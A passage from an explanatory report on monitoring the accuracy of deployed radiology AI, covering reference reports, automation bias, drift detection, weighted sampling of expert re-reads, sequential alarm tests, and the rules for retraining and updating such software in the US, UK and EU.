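Counting how often an algorithm runs can show that it has stopped, but not that its outlines are wrong. Mayo relies on the people who use the results to find those errors. It keeps the corrected outlines from three algorithms and compares them with the originals, but a specialist who starts from the software's outline may leave small errors uncorrected. Tickets can't be used to calculate an error rate because they are a targeted sample and the sampling fraction is unknown. Cook and colleagues don't mention any random re-reading.

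### Routine reports as a reference

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a national registry that compares AI software's results with radiologists' routine reports. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals send the software's results and the reports with patients' identities removed. A large language model reads each report and records, for example, whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. ACR calls this answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it.

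Participation in the Assess-AI registry costs between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations. ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes a monthly dashboard that compares each hospital's agreement rate with the national rate for the same software. If disagreements increase, the hospital can look up the cases behind its own firewall and search for the cause. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully live in the registry, with dozens more preparing to join.

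An overall agreement rate can hide failures, as the overall error rate did in Tamil Nadu. If 5% of head scans show bleeding, a program that never flagged bleeding would still agree with 95% of accurate reports.

Reports can also be wrong or unclear. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read reports on 332,809 head scans from 37 American practices. Aidoc's software had flagged 13,569 of the scans as showing bleeding, and radiologists re-read 200 cases. The language model almost always interpreted the reports correctly, but the reports had identified only 93.6% of the bleeds in the sample. A registry would count a correct flag as a false alarm whenever the report had missed the bleed. According to a later paper on the same problem, all 200 cases came from the flagged scans,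 so re-reading them could not reveal bleeds that the software had missed.

That later paper is *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, by Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025). They used nine language models to read reports on 29,766 head scans, from 14 hospitals, that a Viz.ai program had checked for bleeding. Two radiologists then checked 1,726 of the reports, including every case in which the program disagreed with the language models' consensus. They found 236 of these reports (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. Some recorded only that nothing had changed since the last scan. The language models also often misclassified bruising of the scalp as bleeding inside the skull.

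Flanders and colleagues scored Viz.ai's program against four references that differed only in the language models used to read the reports. The scores were correlation coefficients, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, and they ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. A registry that changed its language model could therefore report a change in the program's performance when there was none.

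### When reports follow the software

The radiologists in that study could see the software's result while they dictated their reports. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge that this causes incorporation bias, in which the result under test influences the reference. If the software misses a bleed and the radiologist trusts it, the report will be wrong too, and the registry will record agreement.

Suppose 1,000 scans show bleeding and the software flags 900 of them, all of which the radiologists confirm. Its true sensitivity is 90%. If the radiologists find 60 of the 100 bleeds it missed, its sensitivity calculated from their reports is 900 ÷ 960, or 93.8%. If they come to rely on the software and find only 30, its apparent sensitivity rises to 900 ÷ 930, or 96.8%, even though the number of bleeds missed by both the software and the radiologists has risen from 40 to 70.

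*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which readers showed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. The researchers did not test how readers respond when the AI software misses an aneurysm, the error that matters most here, but they thought such misses could lead readers to overlook more aneurysms.

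Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (September 2026) tracked this reliance over time in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject the software's findings on 180 chest X-rays, spread over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70% to about 83%, according to their model. No individual reader's change was large enough to set off an alarm, and without a reference reading nobody could tell whether the readers had become too trusting or had learned when the software was right.

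A report is independent of the software only if the radiologist wrote it without seeing the software's result. The Birmingham study of ChestLink came closer to this independence by using existing reports. A department that already shows results to its radiologists could hide them for a random few per cent of scans until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. For software that gives urgent warnings, the department would have to either leave it out or reveal the result as soon as the opinion is recorded.

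### Reviews triggered by a warning sign

The simplest way to choose cases for expert review is to select those in which the software and the radiologist's report disagree. *Using a Large Language Model for Postdeployment Monitoring* describes a system for monitoring software that detects blood clots in the lungs. A language model classified the reports on 11,999 scans, and radiologists reviewed the cases in which the report and the software differed. The developers treated a sustained rise in the discrepancy rate above its expected range as a sign of drift. Reviewing disagreements efficiently finds errors made by either the software or the radiologist, but it cannot find errors that both make.

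A second program can take the place of the report. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, ran a group of other models alongside a commercial bleed detector on 2,919 scans and used their agreement to estimate how far to trust each result. The method doesn't need access to the commercial program's internal calculations, and it gives the radiologist a warning while the scan is still on the screen. Mistakes that all the models share would again go unnoticed.

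Departments can also choose cases in which the program has low confidence. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) recommends using a model's uncertainty to decide which cases experts should review first when reference readings are slow to arrive. Like AutoPap's ranking of cervical smears, this method misses errors the program makes with high confidence.

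A third option is to review unusual images. Luis and colleagues converted 898 chest X-rays into numerical descriptions and measured how far each lay from the average. The method picked out 78 as outliers, and 90% of those had quality problems, such as poor positioning, or contained implants or other artefacts. The researchers had set the threshold to pick out slightly less than a tenth of any set of images, so the count of 78 means little by itself. Staff can still use the outliers as a list of X-rays to inspect and perhaps repeat.

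### When the images change

Checking for individual odd images can miss a change in the whole collection. If a clinic starts to see mostly older patients, each image may look ordinary even though the overall mix has changed. Drift detectors compare two groups of images, usually one from the validation study and one from recent practice, and test whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

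Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated such changes with 130,486 retinal images from California. They trained a program to grade diabetic retinopathy, then tried three detectors:

- A classifier learns to tell old images from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it has not seen, the two groups differ.
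- A deep kernel test learns a measure of distance between the two groups and checks whether they are further apart than chance would explain.
- A third method compares the grading program's own outputs for the two groups, and does not have to train on the new images.

The classifier did best overall. The table gives its results alongside the grading program's accuracy on each kind of image. Across all images, the program's sensitivity for referable disease was 66% and its specificity was 98%.

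| New images contain only | Images from each group | Chance of detecting the change | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest gradable quality | 1,000 | 100% | 66% | 97% |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 1,000 | 100% | 82% | 96% |
| White patients | 600 | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Women | 30,500 | 79% | 66% | 98% |
| Ungradable photographs | 150 | 100% | Unknown | Unknown |

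The detector could not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. It responded just as reliably when sensitivity rose to 82% as when it fell to 54%. With enough images, it could also detect a switch to images from women only, which made no difference to either measure. Koch and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

These changes were also extreme, with one kind of patient or image replacing the whole mixture. Detection rates fell when the researchers made poor images only somewhat more common. A new scanner at one site in a large network might therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

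Accuracy can also fall when the images have not changed. If a new guideline lowers the size at which lung nodules need follow-up, some X-rays that the software would have been right to call normal last year should now be flagged. Statisticians call this concept drift, a change in the relationship between the image and the right answer. A faulty software update could also reduce accuracy. A detector that examines only images would miss both problems. One that examines the software's outputs might detect the update but not the guideline change. Expert readings done to the current standard could reveal either.

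### Combining random and targeted review

A department can use the same review to find errors and measure their rate if every case has a known chance of selection. It selects a larger share of the suspicious cases but still draws some ordinary ones at random. Analysts then weight each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten cases.

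In this hypothetical example, software produces 10,000 results. Of these, 1,000 count as suspicious because of disagreement, low confidence or an unusual image. The reviewers recognize every error they see.

| | Suspicious | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| True errors | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Chance of review | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | |
| Results reviewed | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
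| Errors found | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Weight of each error | 2 | 10 | |
| Estimated errors | 100 | 90 | 190 |

Dividing 59 errors by 1,400 reviews gives an error rate of 4.2%, more than twice the true rate of 1.9%. The weighted sum, (50 × 2) + (9 × 10), gives the correct total of 190 errors in 10,000 results.

The unweighted rate can even move in the opposite direction to the true rate. Suppose errors in the ordinary group double to 180, which raises the true rate to 2.8%. In the same period, the department saves time by reviewing only a quarter of the suspicious cases. Reviewers now find 25 errors among 250 suspicious results and 18 among 900 ordinary ones. The unweighted rate falls to 3.7%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the AI has improved. The weighted estimate is (25 × 4) + (18 × 10), or 280 errors, which gives the correct rate of 2.8%.

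A simple random sample of 1,400 would find about 27 errors instead of 59, and its estimate would be slightly less precise. Reviewing only the suspicious group would find up to 100 errors but give no information about the 90 in the ordinary group. The mixed design seems the best use of the experts' time if the department records each case's chance of being reviewed when it selects the cases, since those chances may be impossible to work out months later.

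The ordinary group still needs a reasonably large sample. With the figures in the table, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1.3% to 2.5%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the nine errors in the ordinary group. If the department reviewed only one ordinary case in 100, it would expect to find about one error in that group, and each error found would move the estimated rate by a percentage point.

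Flanders and colleagues' study is a real example of this problem. Most of the reports their radiologists checked came from disagreements, which are harder than average. Their best single language model had a specificity of only 72% on those reports, and they warn that the figures understate the models' overall performance. If they had also checked a known random fraction of the agreements, they could have weighted the two groups to estimate performance on all 29,766 scans.

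The same method could suit a hospital with many algorithms. At Mayo, reviewing 10% of each algorithm's results would mean more than 1,000 reviews a week, most of them for the body-composition algorithm and fewer than one a week for each of the rarest. Reviewing up to 20 randomly chosen results a week from each algorithm would take about 280 reviews a week. Each reviewed body-composition result would then represent about 400 results, while the hospital would review nearly all results from five of the rarer algorithms.

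### Checking results as they accumulate

Repeating an ordinary statistical test every month, instead of waiting for the full sample, raises the risk of a false alarm because each test is another opportunity for a run of bad luck to produce one. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if staff run it once. If performance has not changed and staff repeat the test on all the results so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With 20 batches, it is about 25%.

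A department can limit false alarms from repeatedly checking the accumulated results by fixing the number of checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one. With ten checks, a significance threshold of about 1% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

Another option is a sequential test, which staff can check as often as they like. Suppose an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 2% is not. The department keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each error doubles the score, because an error is twice as likely at a rate of 2%. Each correct result multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or roughly 0.99. The alarm goes off if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 1% or lower, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

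Five errors in the first 50 re-reads would set off this alarm. If the true error rate were 2%, the alarm would take a little over 800 re-reads on average to go off. The test is slower when the software starts well and then gets worse. After 1,000 re-reads at a 1% error rate, the score would typically have fallen to about 0.04, and a later rise to 2% would take about twice as long to detect.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by never letting the score fall below its starting point. But this means it will eventually give a false alarm, so analysts choose the alarm level based on how long they plan to monitor. Luis and colleagues used 5,000 simulations to choose alarm levels that gave each chart a false-alarm rate of about 5%. They tracked how often the software reported each finding, without knowing whether it was correct.

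Four of the researchers' charts signalled a change, including one for masses in the centre of the chest. Some of these signals may have been due to chance, because the researchers kept separate charts for each finding, program and direction of change and did not correct for the number of charts. Among 40 charts, for example, two false alarms would be expected. The researchers lost the data for one trust because the system deleted it after 30 days, which is a good reason to decide how long to keep records before monitoring starts.

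### A proposed standard

Dolin and colleagues want formal tests like these to become standard for clinical AI. They propose first testing whether the patients, the images or the correct answers have changed since approval. If so, the performance test described earlier comes second. With M₀ as the performance at approval, M₁ as the current performance and τ as the agreed margin, it raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that

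M₀ − M₁ > τ.

For example, if sensitivity was 90% and the margin is five percentage points, the alarm requires strong evidence that sensitivity is now below 85%. After an alarm, the maker would identify the patients affected, collect more reference readings for them and adjust the software.

Testing the AI's performance only after another test detects a change saves expert time. But if the first test examines only images, it would miss a new guideline that changes the correct answers without changing the images, so performance would not be tested. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift that could detect this kind of change, but it needs correct answers for recent cases, and they name the shortage of such answers as a major unsolved problem. Having experts re-read a small random sample of cases would supply some of them.

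The figure of 9% for FDA-registered tools with a surveillance plan appears to come from a 2024 scoping review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues. The review found that 9.0% of the approvals included a prospective study for surveillance after release, which is a narrower criterion than having any surveillance plan. Manufacturers may have plans that the public documents leave out, so the figure is better evidence of limited disclosure than of limited surveillance.

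### What US and EU rules require

American rules focus on reporting harm. Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, explain that the FDA treats most radiology AI as moderate-risk and sets special controls for each type of device. They found that monitoring after release focused on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths, with little systematic checking of whether a device stayed accurate. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a tumour that software missed and nobody noticed would not lead to a report.

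Professional guidance for American hospitals is more demanding than these reporting rules. ACR (2026) announced a practice parameter, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, under which departments should keep an inventory of their AI tools, test each one locally before use, monitor it for drift and decide in advance when to stop using it.

Koch and colleagues explain that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor both performance and harm throughout a device's life. Hillis and colleagues note that the depth of clinical follow-up can vary with the device's purpose and risks, so manufacturers have considerable freedom.

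The EU's AI Act will add to this. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, interpret its monitoring article as covering real-world performance, results for subgroups of patients, drift and software updates. Hospitals' duty to assign competent people to oversee the software also comes from the Act. But the Digital Omnibus amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in medical devices and other products that existing safety laws cover. Khan and Saeed add that the European Commission may limit some requirements where those laws offer equivalent protection. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime.

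None of these American or European rules appears to set a sampling fraction or a minimum number of re-reads for radiology AI. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, records practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. Until regulators provide it, a hospital that wants a guaranteed number of expert re-reads will have to write that number into its monitoring plan or its contract with the manufacturer.

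## Using reviewed images to retrain and update software

Experts who re-read a sample of AI results produce reliably labelled images as well as an error rate. Developers can use these images, including some that the software got wrong, to build a better version. This is easy to do badly, and the new version can end up worse than the old one or appear better without being so.

### From a confirmed error to an update

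Suppose an expert re-reads a retinal photograph that software passed as normal and finds several haemorrhages, and two colleagues agree. Before retraining, the developers should look for the cause, which may be the software's threshold or a dirty lens. Krause and colleagues found that dust spots and other artefacts often resembled microaneurysms and recurred in many images because they came from the camera. One dirty lens could therefore cause dozens of errors that look like a weakness in the software.

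If the model itself is at fault, the developers need more images of the same kind, and experts have to label them all to one standard. Krause and colleagues counted hard exudates within two disc diameters of the macula as referable oedema in the images used to tune their model, but only within one disc diameter in the images used to test it. The model wrongly flagged 97 of 1,734 test images, and some of those flags might have been correct under the wider definition.

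Developers must also decide whether to use each image to build the new version or to test it. FDA guidance issued in December 2024 distinguishes three uses: developers use training data to set the model's internal weights, tuning data to choose among a few trained versions, and test data to measure how well the finished version performs. They must never train the model on test data, and the FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. All images of one patient belong in the same group, because a model trained on a patient's left eye has an unfair advantage when tested on the right. A simple policy is to use randomly sampled images for testing and targeted ones for training, and to assign them before anyone sees the results.

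After retraining, the developers run the old and new versions on the same test images and compare their errors. If the new version meets limits they set in advance, they release it and tell users what has changed. The programme then starts a new record of re-read images.

### What a small set of agreed grades contributed

Krause and colleagues' study is an early example of developers making good use of a small set of carefully labelled images. The researchers had 1,665,151 retinal photographs with ordinary grades and 3,737 with grades agreed by three retina specialists. They trained the model on the large set and used the small one to choose settings such as image resolution and network design. All these images came from collections assembled for development, not from re-reading the results of software in use.

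The researchers then tested the model on 1,958 other images. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for detecting moderate or worse retinopathy. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| | Specialists' majority vote as reference | Specialists' agreed grades as reference |
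|---|---|---|
| Earlier Google model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Same model with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Krause and colleagues conclude that tuning with a small set of agreed grades substantially improved their model. However, the new model was also trained on more images, used a higher resolution and had a different architecture. Resolution alone accounts for 0.018 of the 0.044 gain measured against the agreed grades. They report no comparison between two models that differ only in whether agreed grades guided the tuning, so the contribution of those grades is unknown.

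The agreed grades helped the researchers see which changes worked. When they judged the model by the majority vote, higher resolution seemed to add only about 1% for mild or worse disease. Against the agreed grades, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A microaneurysm that had filled a pixel or less covered about seven pixels at the higher resolution. But the majority vote had called 58 of the 125 mild cases normal, so a model that found disease in those eyes would have appeared wrong.

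### No public example from a live monitor

No public account seems to describe a manufacturer using images from a routine random sample of a deployed program's results to retrain it and then putting the new version into clinical use. Manufacturers may do this without publishing it. Mayo Clinic came close when a review of its artery algorithm led the team to start developing a new model, but failures in everyday use had prompted that review, not a random sample. In Grampian, Kheiron responded to the mammography upgrade by changing Mia's thresholds.

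Tzanis and Klontzas (2025), in *ReclAIm*, automated much of the process in an offline experiment. Their AI agents trained 18 image classifiers on five public datasets, checked each on further images, and retrained any that had declined by more than 5% on at least one measure. Eight of the 18 needed retraining. In the worst case, a classifier for COVID-19 on chest CT scans correctly identified 92% of the images in one of its two classes in the original test, but only 18% in the later check. Retraining brought the figure back to within 2% of the original.

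The program's results for the other class had improved from 91% to 99% at the same time. This can happen when the threshold between two classes is in the wrong place, so moving it might have fixed part of the problem without retraining. Six of the eight retrained models also came from datasets that the researchers had split at random, with no known change in patients or scanners. A hospital that used the 5% rule could retrain models because of chance variation.

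The images that prompted the retraining were also used to test the new model, which makes the retraining look more effective than it was. If an old model did badly on a set of images partly by chance, almost any new model would probably do better on them.

### When the training images contain too much disease

A training set built from targeted samples will not resemble the programme's patients. Suppose 30% of 1,000 training images show disease, but only 4% of people in the programme have it. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model relies on a single sign that appears in 90% of diseased eyes and 10% of healthy ones.

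| | Sign present | Sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased training images | 270 of 340 | 30 of 660 |
| Risk the model learns | 79.4% | 4.5% |
| Diseased people per 10,000 screened | 360 of 1,320 | 40 of 8,680 |
| True risk | 27.3% | 0.46% |

The model would predict about 1,440 cases among 10,000 people, when only 400 have the disease. If the programme referred everyone with a predicted risk above 3%, it would refer the entire population.

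Reweighting corrects this by giving each training image a weight equal to its group's share of the programme divided by its group's share of the training set. The weight is 0.04 ÷ 0.30, or 0.133, for each diseased image and 0.96 ÷ 0.70, or 1.371, for each healthy one. The 270 diseased images with the sign then count as 36, and the 70 healthy ones count as 96. The model learns a risk of 36 ÷ 132, or 27.3%, which is correct. For images without the sign, it learns 4 ÷ 868, or 0.46%.

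Developers can also leave the training alone and correct the model's predictions afterwards. They convert each predicted risk to odds and multiply by the ratio of the two disease odds:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (0.04 ÷ 0.96) ÷ (0.30 ÷ 0.70) = predicted odds × 0.097.

A predicted risk of 79.4% equals odds of 3.86. The corrected odds are 0.375, which is again a risk of 27.3%. Correcting the odds may be better than reweighting, because the 300 diseased images were collected to give the model more disease to learn from, and reweighting makes them count as only 40.

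The uncorrected model still ranks patients in the right order, so checking only its ranking would not reveal the problem. A model may also underestimate risk. Guan and colleagues give the example of one trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and used at a hospital where 20% do.

Both corrections assume that the diseased images are typical of diseased patients and that the healthy images are typical of healthy patients. This assumption fails if reviewers chose blurred images, or those on which the software had low confidence. Developers then need weights based on each image's chance of selection, as in the hospital example. Weighting cannot make up for ordinary cases that had no chance of selection, so the training set also needs some randomly selected images.

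### Labels that copy the software

Automation bias can also put wrong labels on the images used for an update. If an expert accepts the software's mistake and the image goes into the training set, the next version learns to repeat it. If the image goes into the test set, a better version can score lower because its correct answer is counted as an error.

Suppose a test set has 100 diseased images and 900 healthy ones. The old version of the software missed 20 of the diseased images and raised no false alarms. Reviewers who can see its results correct only five of the misses and label the other 15 images healthy. The old version then appears to have a sensitivity of 80 out of 85, or 94%, and a specificity of 100%. A new version that read every image correctly would appear to raise 15 false alarms, giving it a specificity of 98.4%, and a manufacturer that allowed no loss of specificity would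 reject it.

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers whether the errors in their reference readings are independent of the software's errors or tend to coincide with them. The simplest protection against coinciding errors is to hide the software's result from the experts. Tzanis and Klontzas suggest taking labels automatically from radiology reports, which would be much cheaper than new readings. But if the radiologists had seen the software's result, some of its mistakes would end up in the training labels. Using a second AI system as the judge carries a similar risk. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records that participants at the February 2026 meeting warned that the judge might share the first system's blind spots.

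### Test images that developers have already used

An image used to train a model can't fairly test it, because the model may have learned that image without learning to recognize the disease. Reusing a test set to choose between versions of a model can also make the chosen version look more accurate than it is. Suppose developers test ten versions on a set with 100 diseased images, and each version has a true sensitivity of 90%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 94% on average, by luck. Real versions share many errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but it grows as developers test more versions on the same images.

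Studying individual errors has a similar effect. If developers examine a missed haemorrhage and work on detecting similar ones, that image influences the new version even if it never joins the training set. A programme that draws a new random sample every quarter, as Aravind does, could test the current version on each sample, then release those images for training and test the next version on later samples.

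Participants in the MHRA workshop pointed out that a fixed test set becomes less representative as a program's patients and equipment change, but that replacing it alters the standard the program has to meet. Developers can avoid confusion by running the old and new versions of the software on both the old and new test sets. Results on the old set would show whether the new version had lost any earlier ability, and results on the new set would show how each version performs on current patients.

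### New errors in place of old ones

Retraining can change the software's answers on images unrelated to the original error. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 200 diseased images and the new version misses 14. The update might have corrected 12 errors and introduced 6 new ones. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 93%, but six patients who would previously have been referred would now be sent home. An expert should check how serious those six cases are.

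These figures are also weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, their 18 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24% of the time. If the two-to-one split held, a comparison would need about 68 disagreements, and so about 760 images showing the disease, to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. If 4% of patients have the disease, experts would have to re-read about 19,000 randomly chosen images to find that many.

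They can re-read far fewer images if they choose only those on which the versions disagree. When both versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the image cannot affect the difference between their error counts. Suppose both versions read 100,000 new images and disagree on 9% of the diseased ones and 5% of the healthy ones, for a total of 5,160 disagreements. A random sample of 975 of these would include about 68 diseased images. Re-reading the sample would show which version misses less disease, but it would not give either version's error rate.

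Guan and colleagues list several ways to limit forgetting during an update. Developers can mix old images into the new training set, penalize large changes to the model's weights, or freeze parts of the model. Tzanis and Klontzas used such a penalty but did not test whether their retrained models had forgotten anything.

Small losses can also add up. If a manufacturer accepts a one-percentage-point fall in sensitivity with each update, five updates could lower sensitivity by five points even though each update passed. The FDA's guidance calls for comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous one, which would reveal such a decline.

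### How many images retraining needs

Re-reading a sample finds few errors compared with the number of images that retraining uses. In the English example, re-reading 10% of normal results for a million people would find about 175 missed cases a year. Aravind's quarterly samples found about three missed referrals a year, and the 5% sample in the breast-screening example would find less than one cancer. Tzanis and Klontzas retrained each model on a fifth of its dataset, about 330 to 7,100 images.

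The computing took them only five minutes per model on average, but labeling takes much longer. If three experts each spent two minutes on every image, they would need about 33 hours combined to label 330 images and 710 hours to label 7,100. The errors found in a sample are therefore more useful for deciding which images to collect than for training. For example, three missed cases in eyes with small pupils might lead developers to label images of several hundred more such eyes from the archive.

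Sometimes an archive has too few images to retrain a program. Participants at the MHRA workshop discussed this problem with a program made by DeepX AI that helps assess possible skin cancers. British datasets contain few images of darker skin, and training the program to work reliably for every group might take ten times as much data as the country has. Participants considered using foreign or synthetic images, but warned that synthetic images can amplify bias.

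### Approval in advance in the United States

A manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorization for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application for a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release the updates described in it without applying again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the December 2024 version.

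A plan describes each change, explains how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. According to the 2024 text, the plan should identify any triggers for retraining, such as drift or a set amount of new data. A bad result from sampled re-reading could presumably be another trigger. If an update fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update. One question in the guidance is whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version.

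The changes must stay within the device's intended use. Retraining on more images of the same kind can qualify, as can adding a new model of camera. A manufacturer probably could not use a plan to turn software that assists radiologists into software that reports without them. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes a plan for an Apple Watch feature that checks for irregular heart rhythms. The plan set out the range of possible changes to the algorithms and the tests each would have to pass.

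The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will run stored patient data through an updated model and tell patients about important differences. This could help people whose disease the old version missed. In the invented programme at the start, an improved model could read the 81,000 images that nobody had checked and pick out the most suspicious for an expert to review, although it might miss some of the same cases as the old version.

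### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law did not yet provide for such plans at the time of the February workshop, although the MHRA supported them. It had already agreed on five guiding principles with its American and Canadian counterparts, which appear in FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. On 8 May, the MHRA (2026) published draft regulations for comment. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that an approved body, an organization that certifies devices, would have to approve a plan before the manufacturer made the changes. The manufacturer could then make them without full recertification.

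The government has since accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission on AI in healthcare, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (October 2026). The MHRA has also opened a third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate medical AI. This phase focuses on monitoring after release.

The workshop's participants, whose views are not MHRA policy, asked but did not settle whether a poor monitoring result could trigger an update under a plan without a new submission. According to the workshop report, such plans are not generally meant for responding to device failures, which might rule out retraining after poor results in a sample. Participants also thought that a plan should not cover changes that nobody can monitor adequately. That could rule out many updates to chest X-ray software, since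 a single hospital can hardly measure its rate of serious misses.

They agreed that a plan should say when to return to an earlier version of the software, but doubted that every service could go back to working without AI once its staffing had changed. A programme that has reduced its human readers therefore needs to keep the previous version ready for use.

In the European Union, manufacturers must notify the body that certified their device of any substantial or significant change. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) calls this approach inflexible, because a manufacturer whose model trains continuously cannot be certain which changes count. Under the AI Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. But the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, and the Medical Device Regulation has its own requirements for changes.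 A manufacturer that intends to retrain on re-read images should first ask its certifying body which updates will need a new review.
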